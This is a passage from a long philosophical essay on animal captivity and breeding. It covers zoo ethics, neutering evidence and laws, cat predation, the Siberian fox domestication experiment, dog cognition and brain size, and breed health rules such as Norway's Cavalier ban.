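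The research on pacing supports Schmidt. Keepers long believed that carnivores paced because they could not hunt. The 2003 study instead linked pacing to the size of their range, and the 2023 study linked it to a nomadic life. If specialists have needed decades to work out what a polar bear lacks, zoos have good reason to leave it as much choice as they can. But the argument has a limit, because choices can be harmful. Condors that find their own food swallow more lead, and Schmidt's reasoning could justify restricting an animal if its keeper really did know its needs better than it did.

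Lori Gruen, in *Ethics and Animals* (2011), thinks that Cochrane sets the standard for autonomy too high. Animals direct their own lives without reflecting on their goals. They decide where to go, whom to spend time with and when to eat, and they resist when someone prevents them. Captivity replaces many of those decisions with a keeper's timetable, which Gruen counts as a harm even if the animal feels no pain. Cochrane could answer that a zoo can offer choices inside an enclosure, such as several companions or a door to a quiet den. They would then disagree about whether it matters that someone else has fixed the range of choices. Gruen accepts that many captive animals could not survive release, and she favours sanctuaries that let them make as many of their own daily decisions as possible.

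In *Against Zoos* (1985), Dale Jamieson argues that captivity stops wild animals from gathering their own food and forming their own social order, so there is a moral presumption against it that only important benefits could overcome. He considers amusement, education, research and the preservation of species, and finds none sufficient. On preservation, he asks whether it is really better to confine a few unlucky mountain gorillas than to let the species die out. He thinks people who say yes are sacrificing individual gorillas to an abstraction, the species.

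Jamieson is right that a species can't enjoy being saved. But his presumption assumes that liberty matters to animals apart from its effects on their welfare, which Cochrane denies. It is also harder to apply to animals born in a zoo. The zoo did not take Marius from a life in the wild, and he would not have existed without the breeding programme. This doesn't settle the matter, since bringing someone into existence gives nobody a licence to confine them.

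### A being that frames its own goals

These philosophers would disagree much less about a being that frames and revises its own goals than they do about antelopes. Cochrane permits good zoos because he thinks most animals have no interest in freedom for its own sake. Such a being would have that interest, so by his reasoning its keeper would wrong it by confining it, even in comfort, without a weighty reason.

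Schmidt's argument would also apply more strongly, because a being that revises its goals will want things that neither it nor its keeper can predict. A keeper with excellent foresight could weaken this argument by learning which options the being would come to need. Such foresight would not weaken Cochrane's argument, because knowing what someone will choose is different from letting them choose it.

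Gruen's view would protect the being's ordinary decisions as well as its large plans, including decisions the keeper thought unwise. If the being could not be released safely, the keeper would still owe it as much control over its daily life as possible. Jamieson's presumption would require the keeper to justify the confinement, and it would not be enough to show that the being was healthy or that its species would otherwise disappear.

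All four could accept some restrictions, such as quarantine during an epidemic, because other individuals have interests too. The being might also like the enclosure and decide to stay. On Cochrane's account, staying would then be part of its own plan for its life, provided it could change its mind and leave.

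## Neutering and confining cats and dogs

Copenhagen Zoo lets its giraffes breed and kills the young it can't place. Most American pet owners instead prevent births by neutering their animals. *Neutering of cats and dogs in Ireland* cites a US study that found neutering rates of 64% in dogs and 82% in cats. A vet removes a male's testicles, or a female's ovaries and often her womb, which permanently ends the animal's fertility and removes the main source of its sex hormones. Many of these owners are devoted to their animals. In a 2023 Pew survey cited in *Dog Neuter, Yes or No?*, 97% of American pet owners considered their pets part of the family.

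### Why owners neuter

Routine neutering is fairly new. *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bath Water* dates its rise in the United States to the early 1970s, when people became concerned about the number of strays, and the first subsidized neutering clinic opened in 1971. Shelters were then killing millions of unwanted dogs and cats a year. *An Ancient Practice but a New Paradigm* (Hart and Hart, 2021) reports that neutering at six months became standard American practice.

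Some of the usual reasons for neutering concern the animal itself, while others concern other animals or the owner. Removing a female's womb and ovaries protects her from womb infections, and doing it early makes mammary tumours much rarer. Preventing a litter helps other animals, because the puppies would have competed with shelter dogs for homes. The owner avoids dealing with a female in heat or a male that mounts visitors.

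Owners often give up dogs that bite, destroy things or soil the house, so a dog that behaves better after neutering may keep its home. But this benefits the dog only because its owner would otherwise have given it up. The improvement is also uncertain. Science Norway's *Should dogs be neutered?* cites a study in which mounting fell by nearly 70% and fighting by over 60%, while territorial aggression did not change. The study did not account for owners treating their dogs differently afterwards. Gry Løberg, a Norwegian behaviour specialist, warns that castration can make a frightened dog more aggressive.

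### Norway's different rule

Norway's Animal Welfare Act, in the government's English version, gives animals an intrinsic value apart from their usefulness to people. It forbids surgery without a justifiable reason based on the animal's health, but allows castration when "necessary for animal welfare reasons, or other specific reasons", which leaves vets some discretion. According to Veterinary Practice, the earlier law allowed a vet to neuter a dog to treat a disease but not to prevent one.

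Torunn Knævelsrud of the Norwegian Food Safety Authority told Science Norway around 2012 that neutering could never replace training. She did not think the risk of womb infections or mammary tumours was high enough to justify operating on healthy females. Therese Bienek, a vet who had worked in both Norway and America, disagreed. She saw far more bite wounds in Oslo than in America. According to a Norwegian veterinary school pamphlet, an estimated quarter of the country's female dogs develop malignant mammary tumours.

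Knævelsrud treated cats differently. She said Norway had no stray dogs, but cats wander by themselves and produce homeless kittens, and keeping them all indoors would cause its own welfare problem. So Norwegian owners supervise their dogs and leave them intact, but they may neuter their cats and let them roam. Owners can prevent litters either by neutering an animal or by controlling its movements. Supervising a dog takes more of the owner's time than neutering it, and Norway expects owners to spend that time.

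Neutering rates vary widely among other European countries. *Neutering Dogs* cites a study of 461 Swedish dogs in which 99% were intact, while *Dog breeds and conformations in the UK in 2019* found that 44% of 2.2 million British dogs had been neutered. Dogs' bodies are much the same in these countries, so the differences must come mainly from people's beliefs and habits, and from how many dogs roam.

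### Does neutering lengthen a pet's life?

Hoffman, Creevy and Promislow (2013), in *Reproductive Capability Is Associated with Lifespan and Cause of Death in Companion Dogs*, used records of 70,574 dogs that died in North American veterinary teaching hospitals between 1984 and 2004. They left out dogs under a year old. On average, intact dogs died at 7.9 years and sterilized dogs at 9.4. Life expectancy was 13.8% higher in sterilized males than in intact males, and 26.3% higher in sterilized females than in intact females.

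For about 40,000 of the dogs, Hoffman and colleagues also compared causes of death, adjusting for age. They report logarithms of odds ratios, which are converted to odds ratios below. A ratio of 1 would mean that a cause accounted for the same share of deaths in sterilized and intact dogs.

| Cause of death | Sterilized males | Sterilized females |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Infection | 0.63 | 0.61 |
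| Cancer | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| Immune disease | 1.67 | 1.72 |

These figures don't show that sterilization gives dogs cancer. Every dog in the study had died, so if fewer died of infections and injuries, a larger share had to die of something else. *Desexing Dogs*, a 2019 review, criticizes much of the literature for overlooking this and recommends paying more attention to lifespan.

Lifespan comparisons can mislead too, because a dog has to live long enough to have the operation. Suppose neutering has no effect at all, and follow 100 dogs:

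- 20 die at age 2, still intact
- at age 3, owners neuter 40 of the remaining 80
- all 80 die at age 10

The neutered dogs live 10 years on average. The intact dogs average (20 × 2 + 40 × 10) / 60 ≈ 7.3 years. Neutering appears to add 2.7 years, although it has no effect on lifespan.

*Life expectancy and survival analysis for companion dogs and cats in Seoul* provides the clearest real example, reporting a median survival age of 137 days for unspayed female cats. Many were presumably kittens that died before anyone would have spayed them. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding dogs under one year old, but could not eliminate it because they didn't know when each dog was neutered. The differences in causes of death still persisted within age groups.

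Owners who pay for neutering may also be more likely to vaccinate their dogs and keep them away from traffic. Hoffman and colleagues reply that every owner in their data could afford a specialist hospital. This helps account for differences in wealth, but not in how careful owners are.

However, in *The effect of neuter status on longevity in the Rottweiler dog*, Joonè and Konovalov (2023) found that dogs neutered before their first birthday had shorter expected lifespans than intact dogs of the same sex, by 1.5 years for males and one year for females. They studied only 207 early-neutered dogs, all from one breed, but they knew roughly when the dogs were neutered.

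Zoos allow a better comparison, because treated and untreated animals live in similar conditions. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Michael Garratt and colleagues covered 117 mammal species in zoos and aquariums and analyzed 71 earlier studies. The Max Planck Society's *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals* (2025) reports that contraception or sterilization lengthened life by about 10% on average. Female hamadryas baboons on hormonal contraception lived 29% longer, and castrated males 19% longer.

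Males lived longer after castration but not after vasectomy, which leaves the sex hormones intact. This is good evidence that castration itself lengthens life, because males that had vasectomies also had to survive until the operation. Females lived longer after several kinds of treatment, probably because they avoided the strain of pregnancy and nursing. A pet that would not have had young anyway would not gain this benefit. According to the University of Otago, where Garratt works, removing the ovaries also harmed some aspects of health in later life.

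### Joints and breeds

An average can hide serious harm to some dogs. *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for 35 Breeds of Dogs* (Hart, Hart and colleagues, 2020) used about 15 years of records from the University of California, Davis, veterinary hospital. The study had each dog's age at neutering and counted a disease as a possible effect of neutering only if it appeared afterwards.

Most breeds showed no added risk of joint disease or the cancers studied after neutering. Small dogs, Great Danes and Irish Wolfhounds had no increase in joint disorders. But in Labradors, Golden Retrievers and German Shepherds, neutering in the first year raised the rate of joint disorders to two to four times that of intact dogs. Among male German Shepherds with records to at least age eight, 33% of those neutered by about six months had a joint disorder, compared with 2% of intact males. In female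 Golden Retrievers, neutering at any age was associated with more cancer.

Some isolated results are probably due to chance. With 35 breeds, two sexes and two groups of disease, there are 140 comparisons, and about seven would pass the usual 5% threshold even if neutering did nothing. The findings on joint disorders are more convincing because they recur in several large breeds. *Effective options regarding spay or neuter of dogs* describes a similar pattern in mixed-breed dogs weighing 20 kg or more, where neutering before one year commonly tripled the risk. Neutering could also plausibly cause these disorders because sex hormones help to stop bone growth, and dogs neutered before puberty grow taller.

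Spaying probably benefits a cat that roams among intact males, but castrating a German Shepherd at five months probably doesn't benefit the dog, especially if its owner could prevent litters with a fence and a lead. For years, the standard advice was that both operations were an ordinary part of responsible ownership.

### Cats and birds

Neutering a cat doesn't stop it hunting. In *The impact of free-ranging domestic cats on wildlife of the United States*, Loss, Will and Marra (2013) estimated that cats in the US kill 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds and 6.3 to 22.3 billion mammals a year, as Milius reported in Science News. One version of the paper's abstract gives slightly narrower ranges of 1.4 to 3.7 billion birds and 6.9 to 20.7 billion mammals. Before the study, people usually put the number of birds at 500 million.

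The team estimated the billions of bird deaths by reviewing earlier research and building a mathematical model, which drew on 21 publications about predation, according to AVMA's *Cats may be greater threat to wildlife than first thought*. Roughly, such a model multiplies the number of cats by the number of animals each one kills, with separate calculations for pets and unowned cats. The result therefore depends heavily on the inputs. If 50 million unowned cats each killed 30 birds a year, the total would be 1.5 billion. Halving both numbers would cut it to 375 million.

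Critics objected that the model extrapolates from a few local studies to a whole country, and that nobody knows how many unowned cats there are. They also warned that policies based on it could be costly and ineffective. Jane Brunt of the CATalyst Council, a group that promotes cats as pets, feared that the publicity would discourage people from adopting shelter cats. A count of kills also doesn't show how far bird populations fall, because some of the birds would have died soon anyway. Loss and Marra (2017), in *Population impacts of free ranging domestic cats on mainland vertebrates*, later examined the effect on populations and described cats' environmental impact as substantial.

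Even if the true figure is at the low end, cats kill an enormous number of animals. But unowned cats do most of the killing, so confining every pet wouldn't prevent most of these deaths. Many cities instead trap unowned cats, neuter them and release them. According to Loss and Marra, the evidence that this works is severely limited, and the released cats can keep hunting for the rest of their lives.

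Parts of Australia restrict where pet cats may go. In the Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, owners must keep any cat born since 1 July 2022 on their own property, though they may walk it on a lead. Older cats may still roam, except in suburbs with stricter rules. The cut-off date spares cats that are used to going out, which lose more from confinement than cats that have never gone out. In Victoria local councils decide, and many require owners to keep cats in at night or all day.

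### Abbate and Fischer on roaming

In *A Defense of Free-Roaming Cats from a Hedonist Account of Feline Well-being* (2019), the philosopher Cheryl Abbate argues that owners wrong their cats by keeping them indoors permanently. She bases this on the pleasure cats get from patrolling a territory and hunting, which absorb them completely, much as a demanding game absorbs a person. She counts these pleasures as especially valuable. In her view, owners have a duty not to impair their cats' well-being, and the dangers outside do not by themselves justify keeping any cat in permanently. To the objection that cats harm wildlife, she answers that some cats don't hunt, and that the animals cats kill would probably have suffered as much from other causes.

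Fischer (2020) accepts most of what Abbate says about cats, including that toys and climbing frames can't fully replace roaming. He thinks the harm to prey is still decisive, and that owners are responsible for it and usually can't tell whether their own cat hunts. Abbate (2021) quotes his calculation, which uses invented numbers:

- confinement costs the cat 20 units of well-being a day, on a scale of 100
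- a wild animal has 50 units a day and would have lived another 7 days, so its death costs 50 × 7 = 350 units
- one kill therefore equals 350 / 20 = 17.5 days of confinement

On these numbers, an owner should confine any cat that kills more often than once every 17.5 days. Fischer supposes one kill every two weeks, which is slightly more often than that. If the prey would have lived another month, one kill would outweigh 75 days of confinement. If its life was worth only 10 units a day, one kill would outweigh 3.5 days.

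Abbate rejects the assumption that death deprives prey of well-being. If a wild mouse's remaining life would have held more suffering than pleasure, the 350 units should be negative. Horta raised the same doubt about wild lives, and it may be right for many newborn animals. But it is too strong a defence of letting cats roam, because if most prey are better off dead, owners should prefer cats that hunt well, and Abbate would not need to point out that some cats don't hunt. The doubt is also much less plausible for a healthy adult songbird, and Fischer's total leaves out the pain of being caught.

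Fischer's argument for keeping cats indoors is stronger than the opposing one when a cat regularly brings home birds, provided that a bird's well-being counts as much as a cat's. His argument is much weaker for an old cat that sleeps on the porch. A fenced garden or a roofed outdoor run would prevent most of the killing and harm the cat less than life indoors, so an owner should consider these first.

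People also kill birds, hundreds of millions a year through collisions with American buildings alone, but nobody proposes confining the people responsible. According to the abstract of *Re-defending Feline Liberty* (2021), Fischer responds that cats are under human care and are not "full agents", so people may restrict them in ways they may not restrict full agents outside their care. The point about agency has some force, since a cat can't consider a bird's interests and decide to stop. Because people can do this, they have a stronger duty to change their own behaviour. But as with the condors and lead ammunition, human societies have often found it easier to restrict the animal than to change what people do.

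### The case against routine neutering

The American Veterinary Medical Association encourages owners to neuter cats and dogs that they don't intend to breed, while some European veterinary associations prefer to decide case by case, particularly for dogs. Palmer, Corr and Sandøe (2012) conclude in *Inconvenient Desires* that routine neutering probably isn't justified. They object to neutering by default, but their position still allows for neutering many individual animals.

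Someone who cares only about consequences can reach this conclusion from the health evidence, because a rule that suits a roaming cat doesn't suit a well-supervised large dog. Someone who thinks an animal has an interest in keeping its body intact will want a good reason for the operation even when it is harmless. The title also suggests the worry that surgery removes a dog's wish to mate, which is a nuisance to its owner, instead of accommodating it. But an intact dog that never gets to mate may be frustrated, so leaving it intact is clearly kind only if it can do some of what it wants.

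In *Complete bollocks*, Badman-King (2018) argues against Palmer and colleagues, drawing partly on fieldwork with stray dogs in Romania, where many people resist neutering. Strays are the hardest case for a sceptic about neutering because they have no owner to supervise them and their puppies often die young. But a case-by-case rule could also recommend neutering nearly every stray in a Romanian town while leaving most pet dogs in Oslo intact.

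The public doesn't seem to worry much about keeping animals' bodies intact. *The Views of the UK Public Towards Routine Neutering* found strong support for neutering and less opposition based on bodily integrity than the researchers had expected, even among vegans. The sample consisted of people who were easy to recruit, and vets' advice may have strongly influenced their views.

### When to presume consent

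Doctors will operate on an unconscious accident victim without permission, because almost anyone would want to be saved and waiting would be fatal. Parents have a child vaccinated because the child benefits and can't yet judge. In both cases the patient may later be able to say whether the decision was right.

A dog will never understand being neutered. A dog that understood fertility, shelters and hip disease would be so different from a real dog that its choice might not apply to one. Presuming an animal's consent therefore means judging its interests, with help from its behaviour. That justifies removing an infected womb, since any sensible guardian who cared only about the dog would agree to it. Spaying a healthy female to prevent tumours is less clear, because well-informed vets in Norway and America disagree about it.

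A longer life doesn't justify presuming consent either. The Max Planck Society cites disputed historical records suggesting that Korean court eunuchs lived about 18% longer than other men. Few people would conclude from this that a man who couldn't speak for himself would agree to castration. A man may value fatherhood and a dog can't, which weakens the comparison, but a dog can still value the activities that its hormones drive.

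It's also risky to let someone presume another's consent when they benefit from doing so. In the twentieth century, American states sterilized more than 60,000 people, many of them in institutions, and officials often claimed the operation was good for the patient. Pet owners mean far less harm, but an owner tired of a dog's mounting is still a poor judge of whether the dog would agree to castration.

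Appeals to consent only confuse the matter when a restriction is meant to protect others. A cat kept indoors to protect birds gets nothing in return, and we have no reason to suppose it would agree. The owner may still be right to keep it in, just as a state may quarantine a traveller who objects. But the owner then needs evidence that this cat does harm, and should choose the mildest restriction that prevents it.

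Donaldson and Kymlicka, who defend sovereignty for wild animals, regard pets as fellow citizens who can show what they want to people who know them well. Palmer's *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?* (2013) examines how this idea applies to cats. A pet's behaviour is better evidence of how it feels about confinement than about neutering. It is fairly clear that a cat that cries at the door every evening wants to go out, and that one that has lost interest in the garden after a month does not. A dog that struggles at the vet's shows that it dislikes the vet, but it would also struggle before a vaccination, so this is not evidence that it objects to being neutered.

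An owner who misjudges what a cat wants can start letting it out again, but surgically castrating a dog can't be undone, which is a reason to try a less permanent method first. *Beyond Castration and Culling* (Palmer, Pedersen and Sandøe, 2018) discusses using drugs instead of surgery to control animals' sexual behaviour and reproduction. A hormone implant that wears off would let an owner see how a dog fares without its usual hormones before deciding whether to have it castrated.

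## Domestication and dog breeding: changing the animal itself

Castrating a dog changes only that animal, whereas breeders decide which dogs have young and so change what later generations are like, including what they want and fear. Nobody recorded how people first did this to wolves, but geneticists in Siberia have bred foxes for friendliness since 1959 and measured the results.

### Breeding a tame fox

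The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to explain why so many domestic animals have floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, which are rare in wild ones. He suspected that people had originally bred animals for tameness and that the other traits had appeared as a side effect. Genes that affect fear work partly through hormones and brain chemicals, which also influence how a young animal develops, so breeding for calmness might also change the body.

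Trut (1999) describes the experiment, which she led after Belyaev's death, in *Early Canid Domestication*. Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. The team graded the foxes at seven or eight months. Those that fled or bit got the lowest grade, those that only tolerated handling got the middle grade, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people got the highest. By the sixth generation, the team had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs.

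The experimenters let only the tamest foxes breed, which in the later years meant 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. Nobody trained the foxes, and most lived in cages with little human contact, so that any increase in friendliness would come from their genes.

Geneticists estimate the effect of one round of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population's, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes, and R is how far the average rises in the next generation. Trut reports that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. Suppose the average fox scores 4 out of 10 for tameness and the chosen parents average 7. If all of that 35% passes from parent to pup, the next generation will average 4 + 0.35 × 3 ≈ 5. The team then chooses the tamest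 of those pups, and the average rises again.

The sixth-generation figure below comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and the others come from Trut.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th (1999) | 70 to 80% |

The tame foxes seem to be less afraid, not just better at hiding it. Ordinary farm foxes begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks old, but the tame ones begin at nine weeks or later, which gives them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, their resting level of stress hormones was a little over half that of a comparison group, and by the 30th generation it had halved again.

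Most of the 45,000 foxes bred by 1999 never became parents. The institute sold the pelts of those it culled, which paid for much of the experiment.

### The foxes were not wild to begin with

Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had been breeding since the 1880s, according to *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019). This contradicts popular accounts, which often say he turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. A Canadian promoter sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Photographs from the 1920s show people holding and hand-feeding the island's foxes, some of which already had white patches or floppy ears. Trut had acknowledged that the founders came from farms and were tamer than wild foxes, but the Canadian history means their head start was much larger than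 that.

Lord and colleagues accept that breeding changed the foxes' behaviour but doubt that it produced the other traits. White patches occurred in 12% of the tame foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but Canadian farmers had bred for white markings long before, and in a small population a trait can become common by chance. Nobody had shown that the tamest foxes within the tame population were the most likely to have patches. Floppy ears were very rare in both groups.

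Critics reply that finding these traits in the Canadian foxes doesn't refute Belyaev's idea, since those foxes were already partly domesticated. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes this argument to the archaeologist Melinda Zeder. The argument is fair, but Belyaev's experiment is still much weaker evidence than people had thought. The preliminary *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports Lord and colleagues on the timing. It found that the skulls of both farmed groups differed more from those of wild foxes than from each other.

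The Canadian farmers wanted good fur and, as far as Lord and colleagues could find, never set out to breed friendly foxes. But most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and females often ate their young, so calm foxes probably left more descendants. Similarly, the Siberian institute caught 50 wild river otters, and only eight contributed to the next generation. A keeper who confines wild animals and breeds from those that cope is therefore selecting for tolerance of confinement, even without intending to.

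### Wolves, dogs and a box of sausage

Dogs have lived with people for at least 15,000 years, so they might be expected to rely on people more than wolves do. Udell (2015), in *When dogs look back*, tested this with a plastic tub that contained sausage. An animal could open the lid by pulling and biting at it. She gave ten pet dogs, ten shelter dogs and ten wolves used to people two minutes each, once with a familiar person standing by and once alone. Animals that failed both times got another try while the person encouraged them. Smithsonian magazine's *Domestication Seems to Have Made Dogs a Bit Dim* reports how many succeeded:

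| | Person present | Alone | Person encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 8 of 10 | nearly all | – |
| Pet dogs | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Shelter dogs | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 9 |

The dogs spent less time than the wolves working on the tub and more time looking at the person. Some shelter dogs opened the tub once someone encouraged them, so they must have been physically able to open it before. Udell suggested that dogs might generally depend on human action or defer to it.

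Dogs' tendency to give up sooner than wolves may come from upbringing as much as from breeding. An owner who scolds a dog for opening the kitchen bin teaches it to leave containers alone. To separate the effects of upbringing and breeding, Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues (2018) tested 17 dogs and 12 wolves, all hand-raised and kept in packs in much the same way (*Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*). They put food inside a ball or pipe that no animal could open and left it in the animals' home enclosure, with no people in sight. The wolves still kept trying for longer than the dogs.

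Rao and colleagues attribute this to how the two animals find food. Wolves fail in at least half of their hunts, so they must persist or starve. Dogs mostly scavenge human refuse, and do better by moving on to easier food. On this account, a dog that looks at its owner may simply have given up on the box. *The role of domestication and experience in 'looking back' towards humans* (Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues, 2017) found that the less persistent animals looked at people sooner and for longer, whether they were dogs or wolves.

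There is good evidence that dogs give up sooner than wolves when trying to get food out of a box, but we can infer little from it about whether a dog could live without an owner. Many do, on streets and rubbish dumps around the world. They depend on food that people nearby throw away, but not on any one person's care. A pet that has never had to find its own food may be much less able to cope, but that would be an effect of its upbringing.

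### Smaller brains

Garamszegi, Kubinyi and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of relative brain size in dogs*, compared brain volumes across 159 breeds, using CT scans of skulls and earlier measurements. Wolf brains averaged 131 cubic centimetres, compared with about 100 for dog breeds in the same weight range. When the team paired each wolf with a breed of similar weight, they estimated that the wolf's brain was about 24% larger.

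Several findings count against the idea that human care made dogs stupid. Breeds that are genetically further from wolves tend to be newer, and they have larger brains for their body size than older breeds. The researchers wondered whether living closely with human families had favoured larger brains, but they did not test this directly. Herding and working breeds did not have larger brains than lapdogs. Belyaev's tame foxes showed no reduction in brain size, so breeding for tameness doesn't necessarily shrink the brain.

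Wild species can also evolve small brains. Garamszegi and Kolm (2024), in *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, predicted the dog's brain size from its body weight and the brains of its wild relatives. They used each of 11 ancient breeds to represent early dogs, and eight had brains within the predicted range. The clear exception among the species was the raccoon dog, a wild animal whose brain is far smaller than predicted. It hibernates, and a large brain uses a lot of energy over a long winter.

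Even where dogs' brains have shrunk, we can't tell from volume alone what they have lost. Dogs are better than wolves at some things, such as following a pointing finger, and an animal that no longer hunts may need less brain without being helpless.

### Loving a breed at the dogs' expense

The clearest harm from breeding is physical. Breeders of pugs, French Bulldogs and English Bulldogs have shortened the skull much more than the soft tissue inside it, so the tissue crowds the airway. Many of these dogs struggle to breathe, especially when they run or pant to cool down. *The epidemiology of upper respiratory tract disorders*, a study of insured Swedish dogs, compared 13 breeds at high risk of airway disease. Vets diagnosed the eight flat-faced breeds almost a year earlier than the other five.

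*‘Teleonomes in Tatters’*, a review of the costs of extreme body shapes, cites a study in which vets diagnosed 24% more disorders a year in flat-faced dogs than in crossbreeds. Of 30 common disorders, flat-faced dogs had higher odds of eight, lower odds of two, and no clear difference in the rest.

Estimates of how long these dogs live vary widely. *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* gives French Bulldogs in the United Kingdom a life expectancy at birth of 4.5 years, compared with 12.7 for Jack Russell Terriers. *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) used records of 584,734 British dogs, about half of them still alive. Its estimates of median lifespan include 9.8 years for both French and English Bulldogs, 11.6 for pugs and 13.1 for Labradors. A later *Author Correction* repeats these figures.

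Much of the gap between 4.5 and 9.8 years probably comes from the French Bulldog's sudden popularity. Suppose that one dog in ten dies at age 2 and the rest at age 10, for an average lifespan of 9.2 years. Breeders produced 100 puppies a year until five years ago and have produced 1,000 a year since. This year's deaths are:

- 10% of the 1,000 dogs born two years ago: 100 deaths at age 2
- 90% of the 100 dogs born ten years ago: 90 deaths at age 10

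The average age at death is (100 × 2 + 90 × 10) / 190 ≈ 5.8 years, even though no dog's life expectancy has changed. The real French Bulldog population was also young. *Epidemiological associations between brachycephaly and upper respiratory tract disorders in dogs* used English clinic records from 2009 to 2014 and reported a median age of 1.2 years for French Bulldogs, compared with 6.9 for West Highland White Terriers. This makes 9.8 years a more believable figure than 4.5, because it draws on living dogs as well as dead ones. Even by that figure, French Bulldogs typically die more than three years younger than Labradors, although small dogs usually outlive large ones.

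The people who breed and buy these dogs are often devoted to them. Many are drawn to the flat face and large eyes, which resemble a baby's. A breeder may also care about the breed itself, its history and look, and so want to preserve the feature that makes the dogs ill. Breeders who care for the breed in this way can keep its shape unchanged for a century while each dog has trouble breathing.

### Norway's ruling and newer rules

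Norway's Animal Welfare Act requires breeding to encourage robust animals that function well and have good health. *To breed or not to breed that is the question* (2025) recounts how the Norwegian Society for the Protection of Animals sued the national kennel club, two breed clubs and six breeders in 2020. The society argued that breeding Cavalier King Charles Spaniels and English Bulldogs broke this law. Cavaliers are prone to heart disease and to a skull malformation that can cause severe pain.

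The case reached the Supreme Court of Norway, which ruled on 10 October 2023 that breeding Cavaliers is unlawful but breeding English Bulldogs under a specific programme is not, according to the court's summary, *Breeding of the Cavalier King Charles spaniel is a violation* (2023). *Norwegian Supreme Court Upholds Ban on Breeding Cavalier King Charles Spaniels* (2023) reports that the judges were unanimous and describes the ban as covering purebred Cavaliers. That would still allow crossing them with healthier dogs.

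The bulldog part of the ruling required little change from breeders. In *English Bulldogs can still be bred*, the Norwegian Kennel Club says the required health tests are identical to its existing ones, so responsible breeders won't need to change anything. In Science Norway's *Why Norway has banned the breeding of Cavalier King Charles Spaniels*, a Norwegian professor says the court made a mistake about bulldogs. The lifespans of British bulldogs give some support to the professor's view, though Norwegian bulldogs may be healthier.

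Other governments have started to regulate body shape. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on common rules for breeding dogs and cats, including limits on extreme physical traits that harm welfare. The Netherlands has gone further, and since January 2026 has banned people from acquiring hairless cats and cats with folded ears.

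### Francione: no more pets

These laws aim at healthier dogs, but Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, thinks people should stop breeding dogs altogether. He and Anna Charlton set out the argument in *The Case Against Pets* (2016). A pet depends on its owner for food, water, exercise, company and even the chance to relieve itself. Unlike a child, it stays dependent for life, and people bred it to be compliant. Francione thinks good treatment can't put this right, because the wrong lies in creating a being that will always be in someone else's power. He and Charlton live with rescued dogs and believe people owe existing animals excellent care, but they would neuter them all and let domesticated species die out.

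Francione's argument gives a reason why even a healthy, happy dog might be a moral problem, which the Norwegian law does not. But it exaggerates how helpless dogs are, since street dogs decide for themselves when to eat and whom to live with. It is also unclear whom the breeding wrongs, since a contented Labrador, like Marius the giraffe, would not have existed without it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It also affects the case against breeding pugs, because a longer-nosed puppy from different parents would have been a different dog. Critics of pug breeding can answer that breeders could have produced healthier dogs and chose not to, but Francione can't, because he objects to breeding healthy dogs too.

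### Citizenship and assisted choice

In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka, who want sovereignty for wild animals, reject Francione's view of dependence. They point out that everyone depends on others in infancy, in illness and usually in old age, and that people don't find such lives shameful or wish they didn't exist. They think dependence becomes degrading when the stronger party ignores what the weaker one wants. Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that people wronged animals by domesticating them, but they draw a different remedy from a comparison with slavery. Slave traders took people to America by force, and they argue that the right response was to make the descendants of those people full citizens, not to propose that they stop having children.

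As citizens, dogs would have a right to stay where they live, to receive medical care, and to have their interests counted when people make laws. They would also have a say, through what Donaldson and Kymlicka call dependent agency. The idea comes from work on people with severe intellectual disabilities, who can often express preferences to someone who knows them well. A dog's human companion would offer it choices, watch what it does, and adjust. The dog might choose where to walk or which dogs to spend time with. Where possible, it would also choose its mate, though people could limit births when nobody could look after the young.

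This is a better answer than Francione's for dogs that already exist, since it lets people do more for them than feed them until they die out. But a dog's behaviour is no better a guide to how people should breed dogs than to whether they should neuter them. A pug can show that it would rather rest than climb a hill, but it can't show whether its puppies should have longer muzzles.

### When breeding produces the contentment

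Both positions also have trouble with animals that breeders have made content. Suppose that an animal's calm behaviour is meant to show that its condition suits it. Calm behaviour is evidence for this only if it is more likely when the condition suits the animal than when it doesn't. Take a cage and some invented numbers:

- among wild foxes, 80% would be calm in a cage that suited them and 20% in one that didn't, so calm is 80 / 20 = 4 times as likely in a suitable cage
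- among foxes bred for calmness, 95% would be calm in either cage, so the ratio is 95 / 95 = 1

A keeper can't judge a cage by the calm of a fox bred to be tame. Several of Trut's foxes escaped from the farm for days, and all of them eventually came back. This shows they preferred the farm to the forest, where Trut thought they probably would not have survived. But people had spent decades breeding them to seek human company, so their return can't justify the farm or the breeding.

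Trut reports that her institute sold some of these foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders, whom animal-rights groups had pressed to develop animals that do not suffer stress in captivity. If the breeding worked, the foxes would suffer less, but they would still live in the same cages and be killed for their fur, and campaigners would lose their best evidence against the farms. The philosopher Paul Thompson discusses a similar case. Blind hens seem to cope better with crowding than sighted ones, so a farmer could reduce suffering by breeding hens that can't see. Most people find this repugnant, even if they can't identify any hen that it would make worse off.

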